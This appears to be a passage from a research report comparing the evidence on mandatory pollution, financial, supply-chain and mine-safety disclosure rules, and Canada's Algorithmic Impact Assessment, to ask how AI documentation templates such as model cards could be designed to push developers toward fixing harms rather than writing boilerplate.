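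The reports most likely worked through local pressure, since most customers can't switch to another water company. Customers could complain, call local officials or attend public meetings, and managers may have fixed problems in advance to avoid that. The numbers were also easy to understand, because the report prints each contaminant's level next to the legal limit. Exceeding a limit was already illegal, so the report added pressure to comply with an existing rule.

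### Greenhouse gases in the UK and the US

Since 2013 the UK has required companies listed on the stock market to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies reduced their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins (the share of revenue left after production costs).

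The researchers measured emissions with data from the European carbon market, where accredited verifiers check each plant's figures, so a company could not have produced this result by writing a more flattering annual report. The main weakness is timing, because Britain also began charging power stations an extra carbon tax in 2013, and the estimate depends on separating the tax's effect from the reporting rule's.

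The plants' emissions were already public in the carbon market's registry before 2013. The new rule required companies to add up these scattered figures and put the total in a document that directors sign and shareholders read. Investor pressure is therefore the most likely way the rule had its effect, but some boards may have acted simply because they now had to look at the total.

The United States' Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program publishes emissions for each large facility. Facilities first reported their 2010 emissions, which the EPA released in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that facilities reduced their emissions by 7.9 percent after disclosure.

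Tomar attributes much of this to benchmarking. A cement plant's manager may know how much carbon dioxide the plant emits but not whether that is high for its output. Once rivals' figures are public, the manager can see that similar plants emit less and ask how. Tomar found no comparably clear evidence that measuring emissions and reporting them to the regulator reduced them before the figures were published. Concern about future climate laws also drove part of the response, so some facilities may have been preparing for regulation rather than reacting to their peers.

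The program collected no data from before 2010, so facility reports provide only a short baseline. Power plants are an exception because they had monitored their carbon dioxide for years under other rules. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants in the program reduced their emission rates by about 7 percent. But companies that also owned plants too small to report shifted emissions to those plants, which offset some of the benefit. An AI company could similarly move a risky use to a model that no template covers.

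### Fracking and the water nearby

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas. From 2010 onward, many US states began requiring them to disclose their wells and the fluids they used. Companies could usually withhold ingredients they considered trade secrets, so these disclosures had gaps like those in the AI training-data summaries.

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, studied rivers and streams near the wells. They used public measurements, rather than company disclosures, of salts that fracking wastewater contains in high concentrations. Because states introduced their rules in different years, they could compare water where a rule had taken effect with water where it had not. Salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent after the rules.

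Most of the improvement came from cleaner operation rather than less drilling. Companies polluted less per unit of production, had fewer spills and used fewer hazardous chemicals. The researchers attribute the change to public pressure, because the disclosures helped local and environmental groups organize. A state that adopted a disclosure rule may also have tightened its other drilling rules around the same time, and separating the effects of the two is the hardest part of the study. Water monitors are also unevenly distributed, and most were not installed to detect pollution from fracking.

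This is probably the most encouraging result for people who design AI templates, because measured water quality improved even though the disclosures were incomplete and technical and most residents probably never read them.

### When reporting stops

If disclosure reduces pollution, ending it might let pollution rise again, but there is little evidence on this. In December 2006, EPA let more factories file the short Form A, which contains no quantities, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. Researchers can't use the Toxics Release Inventory to check whether the factories that switched to Form A polluted more in between, because those factories didn't report quantities.

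The US greenhouse gas program may soon provide a much larger test. It covers about 8,200 large emitters (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of emitters (EPA, 2026, fact sheet *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*). The proposal would suspend reporting by oil and gas companies until 2034, according to EPA's final rule on the deadline.

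EPA has not finalized the proposal, but it has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions. In February 2026, it moved the deadline from March 31 to October 30. In October, EPA (2026) moved it again, to March 10, 2027, partly so that companies could benefit from any cuts to the program. Companies are still legally required to report, but they have not yet had to file anything for 2025.

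A university and several states are filling some of the gap. EPA also failed to release its national greenhouse gas inventory two years in a row, and the University of Maryland produced one instead, as Lyon (2026) describes in *The University of Maryland steps up*. Several states are expanding their own reporting rules, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. Companies rely on the federal system, so even the oil and gas industry has sought to keep it, though with weaker methane rules, as Santarsiero (2026) reports in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*.

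A university can estimate a national total from fuel sales and similar statistics, but it can't easily recreate the figures for each facility that managers need to compare themselves with rivals. If the program ends, researchers could use Tomar's finding to predict that facilities that had responded most to their peers' figures would stop improving first. This would be easiest to check at power plants, as long as the separate rules that make them monitor carbon dioxide stay in force.

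### Which of these features AI templates have

The programs that seem to have worked share several features. In the table, "named site" means that readers can connect a figure to a particular polluter or, for AI, to a particular model.

| Feature | Toxics inventory | Water reports | Greenhouse gas reports | Fracking disclosure | AI templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric quantity | Yes, mostly estimates | Yes | Yes | Partly, with trade secrets left out | Optional in model cards, broad ranges in the EU template, required in New York's hiring audits |
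| Common unit | Pounds, whatever the toxicity | Concentration, next to a legal limit | Tons of carbon dioxide or the equivalent | Share of the fluid | Rarely, except the impact ratio in hiring audits |
| Named site | Factory | Utility | Company in the UK, facility in the US | Well | Usually, though one EU summary can cover several models |
| Independent measurement | Air monitors for some chemicals | Partly, since utilities take many of the samples | Verified in the UK, mostly company calculations in the US | Public water monitors | Rarely, except hiring audits and models that outsiders can test |
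| Audience able to act | Neighbors, press, investors | Customers, through local officials | Investors, rival plants | Local and environmental groups | Some business users and regulators, and few of the people affected |

AI templates usually have only one of the five, a named model. New York's hiring audits come closest to having the rest, at least when an employer accepts that the law applies to its tool.

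No study has removed one feature at a time to see which are necessary. Fracking disclosure seems to have worked despite incomplete numbers, perhaps because outsiders could test the water. A common unit can also mislead. The inventory's form combines hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer, with another type of chromium that is not known to, so two factories with the same total can pose very different risks. A single "bias score" for AI models could hide differences in the same way.

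Benchmarking may be the easiest of the four routes to reproduce. AI developers already compare their models on shared tests of ability and compete hard to improve their scores. If every card for a toxicity classifier reported what share of a common set of harmless comments it flagged, developers could see how far behind their rivals they were, even if no customer read the cards.

Local pressure would be much harder to reproduce for AI. People who live near a factory can find out who owns it, and they often vote for the same officials. People whose comments a classifier wrongly removes live in many different countries, and most never learn which model was used.

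## Whether disclosures in company reports changed company conduct

AI templates mostly call for prose, unlike pollution reports, which are mostly numbers. Companies' financial reports contain both, and researchers have studied what happened after regulators required new disclosures in them. The clearest improvement followed a rule that made mine owners report how many safety violations they had. There is much less evidence that describing risks in general terms led companies to reduce them.

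### Risk factors in annual reports

Companies whose shares trade in the United States file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2005 the SEC has required the report to include a section on "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky", a rule quoted in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, by Campbell, Chen and colleagues. This section is the closest equivalent in company reporting to the "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" field of a model card, and it is just as easy to fill with boilerplate. A warning that "our AI products may produce inaccurate or biased output, which could harm our reputation" would apply to almost any company that sells AI.

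Company risk disclosures and AI templates have different readers. The risk factors section of a company report covers what could hurt investors, so a toxicity classifier that wrongly flags comments by gay users belongs there only if the error might cost the company money. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, distinguish reporting that gives investors what they want from reporting meant to "drive change". The second kind also covers a company's effects on other people, as most AI templates do.

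Dyer and colleagues studied 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Over that period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Boilerplate, measured by phrases that many companies share, roughly tripled, as did text repeated from the same company's previous report, so both took up a growing share of the document. References to particular people, places, dates and amounts became less frequent.

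The researchers then used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth in text: risk factors, internal controls (a company's checks on its own accounting) and the valuation of assets. The amount of text on each jumped when a new requirement took effect. Companies to which a requirement was less relevant often wrote more anyway, and their additions were especially generic. A platform that makes every developer fill in every field would probably get similarly generic text from developers to whom a field is less relevant.

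Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises against drawing strong conclusions from any one trend in 10-K disclosure. Longer reports aren't necessarily worse, and repeating a warning may help someone who reads only one section.

Investors can still learn something from risk factors. Campbell and colleagues found that riskier companies list more of them and devote more space to the kind of risk they face. Changes to risk factors are also informative, as are changes to mutual fund disclosures. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors during the year had significantly lower stock returns around the filing date.

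But none of these results shows that a company reduced a risk after describing it. For example, investors may pay less for a company's shares after learning that its only factory is on a flood plain, but the company may not move the factory.

### How liability rewards a long list

US law gives companies a reason to mention every risk they can think of. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company that makes a forecast gets some protection from lawsuits if it also gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. If a company lists 40 risks and one of them happens, its lawyers can point to the warning. If the company had left that risk out, shareholders could argue that it had misled them. Listing the other 39 added only a few pages, so lawyers have much more reason to add a risk than to delete one.

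The company's protection depends on the warning, whether or not it acts on the problem. A general description is often safer for the company than a detailed one, as with AI training data.

The threat of lawsuits can improve risk disclosures as well as lengthen them. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared the risk factors companies disclosed before and after the SEC made disclosure compulsory. While it was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably. Those differences narrowed once every company had to write the section. That could mean the other companies improved or the careful ones became less careful. Generic text became more common over the same period, which makes a general improvement less likely.

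### Minerals that companies could not trace

Companies must disclose more specific information under the conflict-minerals rule than in their risk factors. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required listed companies to find out where the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from. Congress was concerned that purchases from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and nine neighboring countries were financing armed groups. Companies may still buy minerals from those countries, but since 2014 they have had to report on their inquiries every year.

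Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, examined the first two years of conflict minerals filings, about 1,300 each year. The share of companies that could not determine where their minerals came from was 77 percent in 2014 and 79 percent in 2015, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*. Only 1 percent could say with great certainty that their products were free of conflict minerals.

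Kim and Davis think most companies were telling the truth. A phone maker may be several steps removed from the mine, and its suppliers may not know where the minerals came from either. Companies with more suppliers found it harder to declare their products conflict-free, and spending more on the investigation did not significantly improve the chance of success.

The human rights groups Global Witness and Amnesty International judged companies more harshly in *Digging for Transparency*, finding that almost 80 percent did less than the law required in the first year. (Kim and Davis's 80 percent is a separate figure about what companies knew.) About 85 percent had not contacted the smelters or refiners that processed their minerals. Complicated supply chains make it difficult to get information, but they don't explain why so many companies didn't ask for it.

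Companies that investigate thoroughly may still have to report uncertainty. In 2015, the advocacy group As You Sow praised the chipmaker Intel as the only one of 155 companies it surveyed with a "conflict-free product line". In its 2016 filing, Intel said it could not certify some of its processors, Wi-Fi products and hard drives. Someone counting definite answers would give Intel no credit for those products, though it had probably done more work than other companies that gave the same answer.

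The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) reported that 79 percent of companies that filed in 2015 went on to a fuller investigation, called due diligence, and 67 percent of those could not confirm the source of their minerals. About 97 percent could not tell whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. GAO later published figures for 2022, in *Conflict Minerals*, and for 2023.

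| Year | Counted by | Could not determine the source | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Kim and Davis | 77% | All companies that filed |
| 2015 | Kim and Davis | 79% | All companies that filed |
| 2015 | GAO | 67% | Companies that did due diligence |
| 2022 | GAO | 53% | Companies that did due diligence |
| 2023 | GAO | 62% | Companies that did due diligence |

The two counts for 2015 are further apart than they look. Multiplying GAO's two percentages gives 53 percent of all companies that filed, compared with 79 percent in Kim and Davis's count. GAO and Kim and Davis must have classified some answers differently, so the table is not good evidence of a steady improvement from 77 percent. GAO says the results of companies' inquiries changed little between 2015 and 2022.

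The SEC's conflict minerals rule is still in force. Companies had to file again by June 1, 2026, although the SEC has relaxed enforcement of some due diligence requirements, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015, another supply-chain law, requires even less. Large companies must publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labor out of their business and supply chains, but they can comply by stating that they have done nothing. That answer is clear, and campaigners may be able to use it, but the law doesn't make companies investigate.

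### What happened to smelters and mining areas

Companies changed what they bought under the conflict-minerals rule. However, Schwartz (2015), a law professor who had studied the filings, told a congressional subcommittee that the rule was a failure in its current form because the filings gave too little insight into supply chains.

Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) studied smelters in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. Smelters are the last point at which an auditor can check where metal came from, because nobody can tell once ore from different mines has been melted and refined together. An industry program audits smelters and publishes a list of those that use only conflict-free ore. A phone maker that can't trace its tantalum to a mine may still be able to find out which smelters its suppliers use and check whether they are on the list.

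The share of certified smelters in companies' filings rose gradually after 2014. When a smelter obtained certification, more companies began buying from it, directly or through suppliers. Companies also moved further toward certified smelters when people downloaded their filings more often, which suggests they were protecting their reputations. But the filings may not have created the pressure, because well-known companies attract both more readers and more campaigners, and the campaigners might have pressed them anyway.

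The law's effect on violence is disputed. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, studied eastern Congo from 2004 to 2015 and found that the law increased violence. In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44 percent more common than before the law, looting 51 percent and violence against civilians 28 percent.

Many companies found it easier to stop buying from the region than to trace their minerals. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin stopped buying it. Congo's president also banned small-scale mining in three provinces for six months. Miners lost their livelihoods. Armed groups that had made money from tin, tantalum and tungsten now had reason to rob civilians or to fight over gold, which is easier to smuggle.

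Baik and colleagues found the opposite for a later period. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared mining areas in the ten countries with other areas, before and after companies began filing. Conflicts in those mining areas fell by about 35 percent relative to the other areas.

Studies may disagree partly because they start from different years. A hypothetical district might have 10 violent incidents a year before the law passed in 2010, 15 a year until companies began filing in 2014, and 10 a year after that. Researchers would find that violence fell by a third if they compared the years just before and after filing began, but that it rose by half if they compared the years before 2010 with the next four. Baik and colleagues' data begin in 2010, so some of the decline they found could be recovery from harm that the law had already caused.

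This can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also cover different places and kinds of mine. They partly agree about gold. When Baik and colleagues looked only at small-scale mines in eastern Congo, they found that conflicts fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten were common, but they also found weak evidence that conflicts increased near gold mines.

GAO's 2024 report concluded that the rule had not improved peace and security in the DRC, though experts credited it with better tracing of minerals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Conflict Minerals*. GAO also thought the rule had probably had no effect in neighboring countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven't Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says*. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the rule had effects, but its effectiveness is doubtful.

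Developers might also respond to AI templates by withdrawing, as companies did in the early boycott. A developer who has to report how badly a model handles a minority language could remove the bad figure from the next card either by improving the model or by no longer supporting the language.

### Safety records that were already public

The same 2010 law contained a second disclosure rule, and the evidence for that one is much stronger. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring listed companies to publish their mines' safety records in their financial reports, including citations for serious violations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also file a separate notice within four business days.

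The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had already been publishing all this information about inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test what happens when a company has to repeat public information in a document that investors read.

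They used difference-in-differences, comparing mines owned by 151 listed companies with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC, from 2002 to 2013.

| Outcome | Change relative to other mines |
|---|---|
| Citations per hour of inspection | −11% |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | −13% |
| Coal mined per hour worked | −7.1% |

A serious injury here is one that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept one off work for at least a week. The listed companies' mines averaged 1.45 of these per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. A 13 percent reduction therefore means roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 miners.

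The improvement came with a 7.1 percent fall in output per hour. The researchers estimate that labor costs equal about 12.5 percent of a coal mine's revenue, so the fall adds costs of about 0.9 percent of revenue (0.125 × 7.1). The abstract mistakenly gives 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity.

Citations could also have fallen because inspectors became more lenient once a citation had worse consequences for the company. They could have recorded serious violations as minor ones, which companies don't have to disclose. But minor citations would then probably have risen, and they fell too. Leniency is even less able to explain the decline in injuries, because companies can't easily hide an injury that keeps someone off work for a week, and the penalties for failing to report one include prison.

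A more serious concern is that the Upper Big Branch disaster may have frightened listed companies more than private ones. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues checked this by looking at the 2006 Sago mine explosion, after which Congress passed a safety law that applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded alike to those events, and they also followed similar trends before 2010. Neither check rules out that listed companies reacted more strongly to Upper Big Branch, but together they make the disclosure rule the most likely cause.

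Repeating a public record in company reports could matter for two reasons. First, the agency's database often lists a mine under the name of a subsidiary, so an investor who wanted a company's whole record had to work out which mines it owned. With the new reports, investors no longer had to do this. Second, senior executives have to certify the reports every quarter, which puts the safety record in front of people who can pay to improve it. Something similar happened when UK companies had to total their greenhouse gas emissions, most of which were already public plant by plant.

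Stock market data offer some support for the investor explanation. Before the rule, findings of imminent danger appeared only on the agency's website, and share prices didn't noticeably react. Once companies also had to file notices, prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent over five days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings after such notices, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. However, the price effects are statistically weak, and 114 of the 151 companies never filed a notice in the period studied. If investors drove the improvement at those companies, it was mostly because managers anticipated their reaction.

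### China's social-responsibility reports

In 2008 China introduced a broader requirement, ordering companies in two stock market indexes to publish reports on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers matters such as pollution, working conditions and charity. The order did not require them to spend anything on these. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) compared these companies with others that did not have to report.

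The reporting companies became less profitable. Their sales fell and their costs rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the companies closed some production and spent more on pollution control and staff. Pollution fell most in the cities where the largest share of companies had to report. *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that industrial wastewater in those cities fell by 28 percent and sulfur dioxide by 24 percent between 2006 and 2011.

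These percentages probably overstate the reports' effect. China was also pursuing national targets for cutting sulfur dioxide in those years, and officials may have pushed harder in cities with many large listed companies. The measurements also cover whole cities, so they can't show that the reporting companies cut their own pollution.

State-controlled companies accounted for most of the lost profit, while the reduction in pollution came mainly from cities where companies outside state control had to report. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers of state companies spent more on social responsibility but less efficiently, perhaps to please officials. Higher spending after a disclosure rule is therefore weak evidence that the problem is getting smaller.

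A later Chinese rule shows how disclosure can draw effort away from problems it doesn't cover. Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024), in *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, studied companies that had to report what they had done for a national anti-poverty campaign. These companies donated more than others and also polluted more. The increase in pollution was larger at companies that were short of money or faced more competition, as one would expect if the donations came partly out of environmental spending.

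In *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, Jiang and the same colleagues report that the companies received more government subsidies and more loans from state-owned banks in exchange. An AI template that singles out one prominent measure, such as a bias score, could have a similar side effect if developers test less for other harms in order to improve that measure.

It is hard to know how much of this would happen outside China. *Does Disclosure Mandate Affect Firms Contribution to Poverty Alleviation* argues that political considerations often outweigh economic ones for Chinese companies. A Chinese company may treat a request for information as a sign of what the government wants it to do. A developer who gets a questionnaire from Hugging Face doesn't face that pressure.

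### Why counts gave clearer results than narratives

| Disclosure | What companies report | Who establishes the facts | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Descriptions of possible problems | The company | Longer reports, with no demonstrated reduction in risk |
| Conflict minerals | An account of inquiries, often with a list of smelters | The company, with outside audits of smelters | More use of certified smelters, with disputed effects on violence |
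| Mine safety | Counts of violations and deaths, and prompt notice of dangers | Mostly government inspectors | Fewer violations and serious injuries |
| Social responsibility in China | Reports on many subjects | The company | Less pollution in the most affected cities, and lower profits |

An inspector issues each citation for a particular breach at a particular mine, so the mine's manager knows what to fix, and fixing it makes a lower number of citations likely next year. The manager can't lower that number by rewording a report, whereas a company can make its risk factors look better just by editing them. Investors give a company little credit for removing a risk, because they can't tell whether a shorter list means the company is safer or less candid.

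The conflict-minerals rule had mixed results. Most companies couldn't say where their minerals came from, but many could identify their smelters, and researchers found a change in behavior there. The audited list of smelters seems to have mattered at least as much as the filings.

However, no study gave some companies a narrative form and others a numerical one on the same subject. Researchers can also detect improvements more easily in counts, so companies may have reduced some of the risks they described without researchers noticing. The mine-safety rule also had the advantage that every citation was for something already illegal and could bring a fine.

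China's reports are the main counterexample. They were broad and often qualitative, yet they preceded large changes, probably because companies expected the government to react. Narrative reports can apparently change conduct when their reader is powerful enough. Christensen, Hail and Leuz similarly conclude in their review of the research that reporting rules often change what companies do because investors or others respond, or because companies expect them to. But they also stress companies' own incentives and the institutions around them, warn of unintended consequences, and call parts of their analysis speculative. They cite figures from a standards board showing that about half of the companies registered with the SEC gave generic information about sustainability.

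### Where AI developers differ

The mine-safety result doesn't transfer easily to AI, partly because Midjourney and most people who upload models to Hugging Face have no publicly traded shares for investors to sell after a bad report. The mine study used owners outside the SEC's rules as its comparison group, so it can't show how those owners would have responded to the rules. Private firms improved faster than listed ones when the EPA added chemicals to the toxics inventory, which gives some reason for optimism, but those firms had neighbors and regulators to worry about.

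Investors may react less to AI disclosures from listed developers whose main business is not AI. Safety notices moved the share prices of mining companies more than those of companies in other industries that owned a mine. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so a report that one of its classifiers treats some users unfairly would be unlikely to move its share price.

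AI has few measures as standard as a mine-safety citation. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and apply the same written rules, whereas AI developers usually choose their own tests and decide when to run them. If one company reported ten "AI incidents" and its rival reported two, readers couldn't tell whether the first had worse models, more users or a broader definition of an incident.

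A mine may operate for decades, so its manager has time to improve its record and researchers can compare the same mine before and after a disclosure rule. AI developers often replace a model within months. By the time an annual report described a model's faults, the developer might have withdrawn it, and the next model could have different faults. A company could keep a continuous record by reporting on all its models together, but the total number of faults might then rise just because it had released more models.

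## How to design a template that gives developers a reason to mitigate

A good AI template would share the main strength of the mine-safety rule, which is that fixing the problem is the easiest way to give a better answer. In most limitations fields, it is easier to reword the answer. Rewriting the question can change that, but only if someone checks the answer and a bad one has consequences for the developer.

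### Redesigning one field

Suppose a template tells the developer of a toxicity classifier to "Describe any limitations". Six additions make the field harder to satisfy with boilerplate.

| Step | New wording | Answer it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm | "How often does the model flag harmless comments that mention a group of people?" | "The model has some limitations" |
| 2. Require a test and its result | "Run the platform's test and report the rates for harmless comments with and without identity terms" | "The model may be biased" |
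| 3. Ask what changed | "What did you change because of the result, and what are the rates now?" | A bad result with no response |
| 4. Require a reason for "none" | "If you changed nothing, explain why" | "None" |
| 5. Name a person responsible | "Who approved the release with these rates?" | "Our team takes bias seriously" |
| 6. Set a date for revision | "When will you repeat the test? It must be within six months and before any new version" | A result for a model that the developer has since replaced |

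Three developers might answer as follows:

- **A:** "The model may reflect biases in its training data. Users should evaluate it before deployment."
- **B:** "On the platform's test, the model flagged 31 percent of harmless comments with identity terms and 6 percent of others."
- **C:** "On the platform's test, the model flagged 31 percent of harmless comments with identity terms and 6 percent of others. We added 5,000 harmless comments with identity terms to the training data, and the first rate fell to 12 percent. Ana Ruiz, our head of product, approved the release. We will repeat the test by June 1, 2027."

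The new score below gives one point per requirement. It combines steps 3 and 4, because a developer either changed something or has to explain why not.

| Requirement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording: the field has text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names the harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a test and its result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says what changed, or why nothing did | No | No | Yes |
| Names who approved the release | No | No | Yes |
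| Sets a date | No | No | Yes |
| **New score** | **0 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

Under the old wording, all three developers have completed the field. B has also taken a risk for nothing by admitting a fault that A may share but didn't mention.

A developer who finds no gap can score five under the new wording by reporting the test and explaining that there was nothing to fix. A developer who finds a large gap and writes "We changed nothing because retraining was too expensive" can also score five, so readers need to look at the error rates as well as the score. But that developer has named someone responsible for the decision, and a customer or regulator can ask that person about it.

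The new field covers only one harm, so the template still needs an open question about which other harms developers looked for. Developers could also train on the platform's test comments if they could see them all, so the platform should keep some secret and test with those itself.

Some of the six steps have been tried in practice. For example, Stanford's ethics review began requiring mitigations because applicants tended to name a risk and then dismiss it. But nobody seems to have tested which steps matter most.

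### Prompting developers while they work

Even a good question may have little effect if the developer first sees it after finishing the model. Bhat and colleagues built DocML to raise the questions earlier. It works inside a computational notebook, where data scientists write and run code, and shows the sections of a model card beside the code. It displays a short description when the user points at a section's title, links to good examples, and connects parts of the card to the code they describe. It also warns about empty sections when the user exports the card.

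They tested the tool on 16 people, giving it to a randomly chosen half. Everyone had learned about model cards beforehand. Each person received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the code in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to build a new model from the same data and update the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. If the tool had no effect, all three would still fall in the DocML group about 10 percent of the time. One of the three got access to the tool only at the end of the second task because of a technical problem. Without that person, the comparison is two of seven against none of eight, which is even weaker evidence.

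DocML didn't help people find errors. Those with the tool fixed 9 of a possible 24 contradictions, and those without it fixed 10.

The additions on ethics were relevant. One person described how the model might affect two particular groups, and the other two noted that it used race and ethnicity. But Bhat and colleagues compared what people wrote, not whether anyone removed race from a model, so their study is evidence about disclosure rather than mitigation. They also acknowledge that a lab is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just reminded both groups of participants about model cards.

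### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government has a template in which the answers determine what happens next. Under a directive that took effect in 2019, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports decisions about people's rights, benefits or other interests. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calculates the result in four steps:

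1. Add up the points from 65 questions about risk. This is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add up the points from 41 questions about safeguards. This is the mitigation score, with a maximum of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of the maximum (62 points or more), subtract 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise, subtract nothing.
4. Convert the result to a percentage of 169. Up to 25 percent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

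The table shows two hypothetical systems with the same risks. The second has one more point for mitigation.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 90 | 90 |
| Mitigation score | 61 (79%) | 62 (81%) |
| Deduction | 0 | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 (53%) | 76.5 (45%) |
| Impact level | III | II |

At Level III, a person must make the final decision. At Level II, the software may decide without direct human involvement, although at least one qualified expert must review the system. Reaching 62 points could therefore save a department a lot of staff time, which is a much stronger incentive than a model card offers.

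The incentive is uneven, though. A department that raises its mitigation score from 30 to 60 gets no deduction, and one that goes from 62 to 77 gets no further deduction. A system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III even with the deduction. Departments can also reach 62 without earning any points for consultation, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67. A smaller deduction for every few points would reward more departments for improving.

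The reward is also odd, because a department can earn the right to remove the human decision-maker by adding privacy safeguards, even if the main risk is that the software makes bad decisions.

### How departments complete the assessment

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* page gives a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37 for a pay assistant, which advises staff who deal with a backlog of public servants' pay problems. The mitigation score earned a deduction that lowered the raw score to 46, but the assistant was at Level II with or without it. An earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation score of 46. If the department used that version, 37 was the lowest mitigation score that qualified for the deduction.

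Some of the department's written answers were weak. It used almost the same sentence about "synthetic data" to explain why the system would have little effect on rights and on privacy, but elsewhere it said the system would use personal information. Its explanation for the environmental rating was "N/A". It rated the effect on health as moderate, but described less stress for staff. Because the question was about "impact" rather than harm, the department got an extra risk point for a benefit.

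The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the scheme, tells departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. Departments publish the second version. The pay assistant's project phase is listed as "Design", but according to the same form, the tool had already cut handling time by an average of 22 percent. Readers can't tell from the published form whether anyone considered the questions before building the prototype.

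*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* reports that some departments published their assessments only after the system was in use. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies wrote the review as Secretariat staff, but it isn't an official government position. At the time of the review, departments had published only five assessments, and no department had faced disciplinary action. A separate count found more than 300 federal AI projects in 2019–20, but many would not have needed an assessment because the rule applied only to certain decisions and to systems developed or bought after April 2020. The pandemic had also diverted staff.

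The Government of Canada has since tightened its rules. Its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* require departments to publish their assessments before launch. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a summary of compliance. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing, according to its page *Progress on AI in government*.

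*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Officials told Kaye that quality had improved but still varied. Early assessments often came from IT departments, and the officials thought that adding lawyers and program specialists improved quality. The immigration department's reply to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023), reported a perfect score for compliance with the directive, but compliance doesn't show how good the assessment answers were.

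At least some outsiders read the assessments closely. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, has investigated the software that affects his clients, and Kaye describes the immigration department's assessments as the main public source of information about that software. A supporting document published with one assessment showed that travel history and country of origin affected how the department sorted applicants.

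None of this shows that a department made a system safer to get a lower level. The government could help researchers find out whether any did by publishing both the design and launch versions of each assessment, which would show the safeguards added in between. It would still be hard to know which of those safeguards the department had already planned.

### Four choices and their costs

Fixed options let readers compare answers and let software score them, but developers can pick the mildest option, and nobody can list every harm in advance. Free text can cover an unexpected harm, but somebody has to read it. For the most important harms, a template can ask for both a number and a short explanation, but this only works if someone sends back explanations like "N/A".

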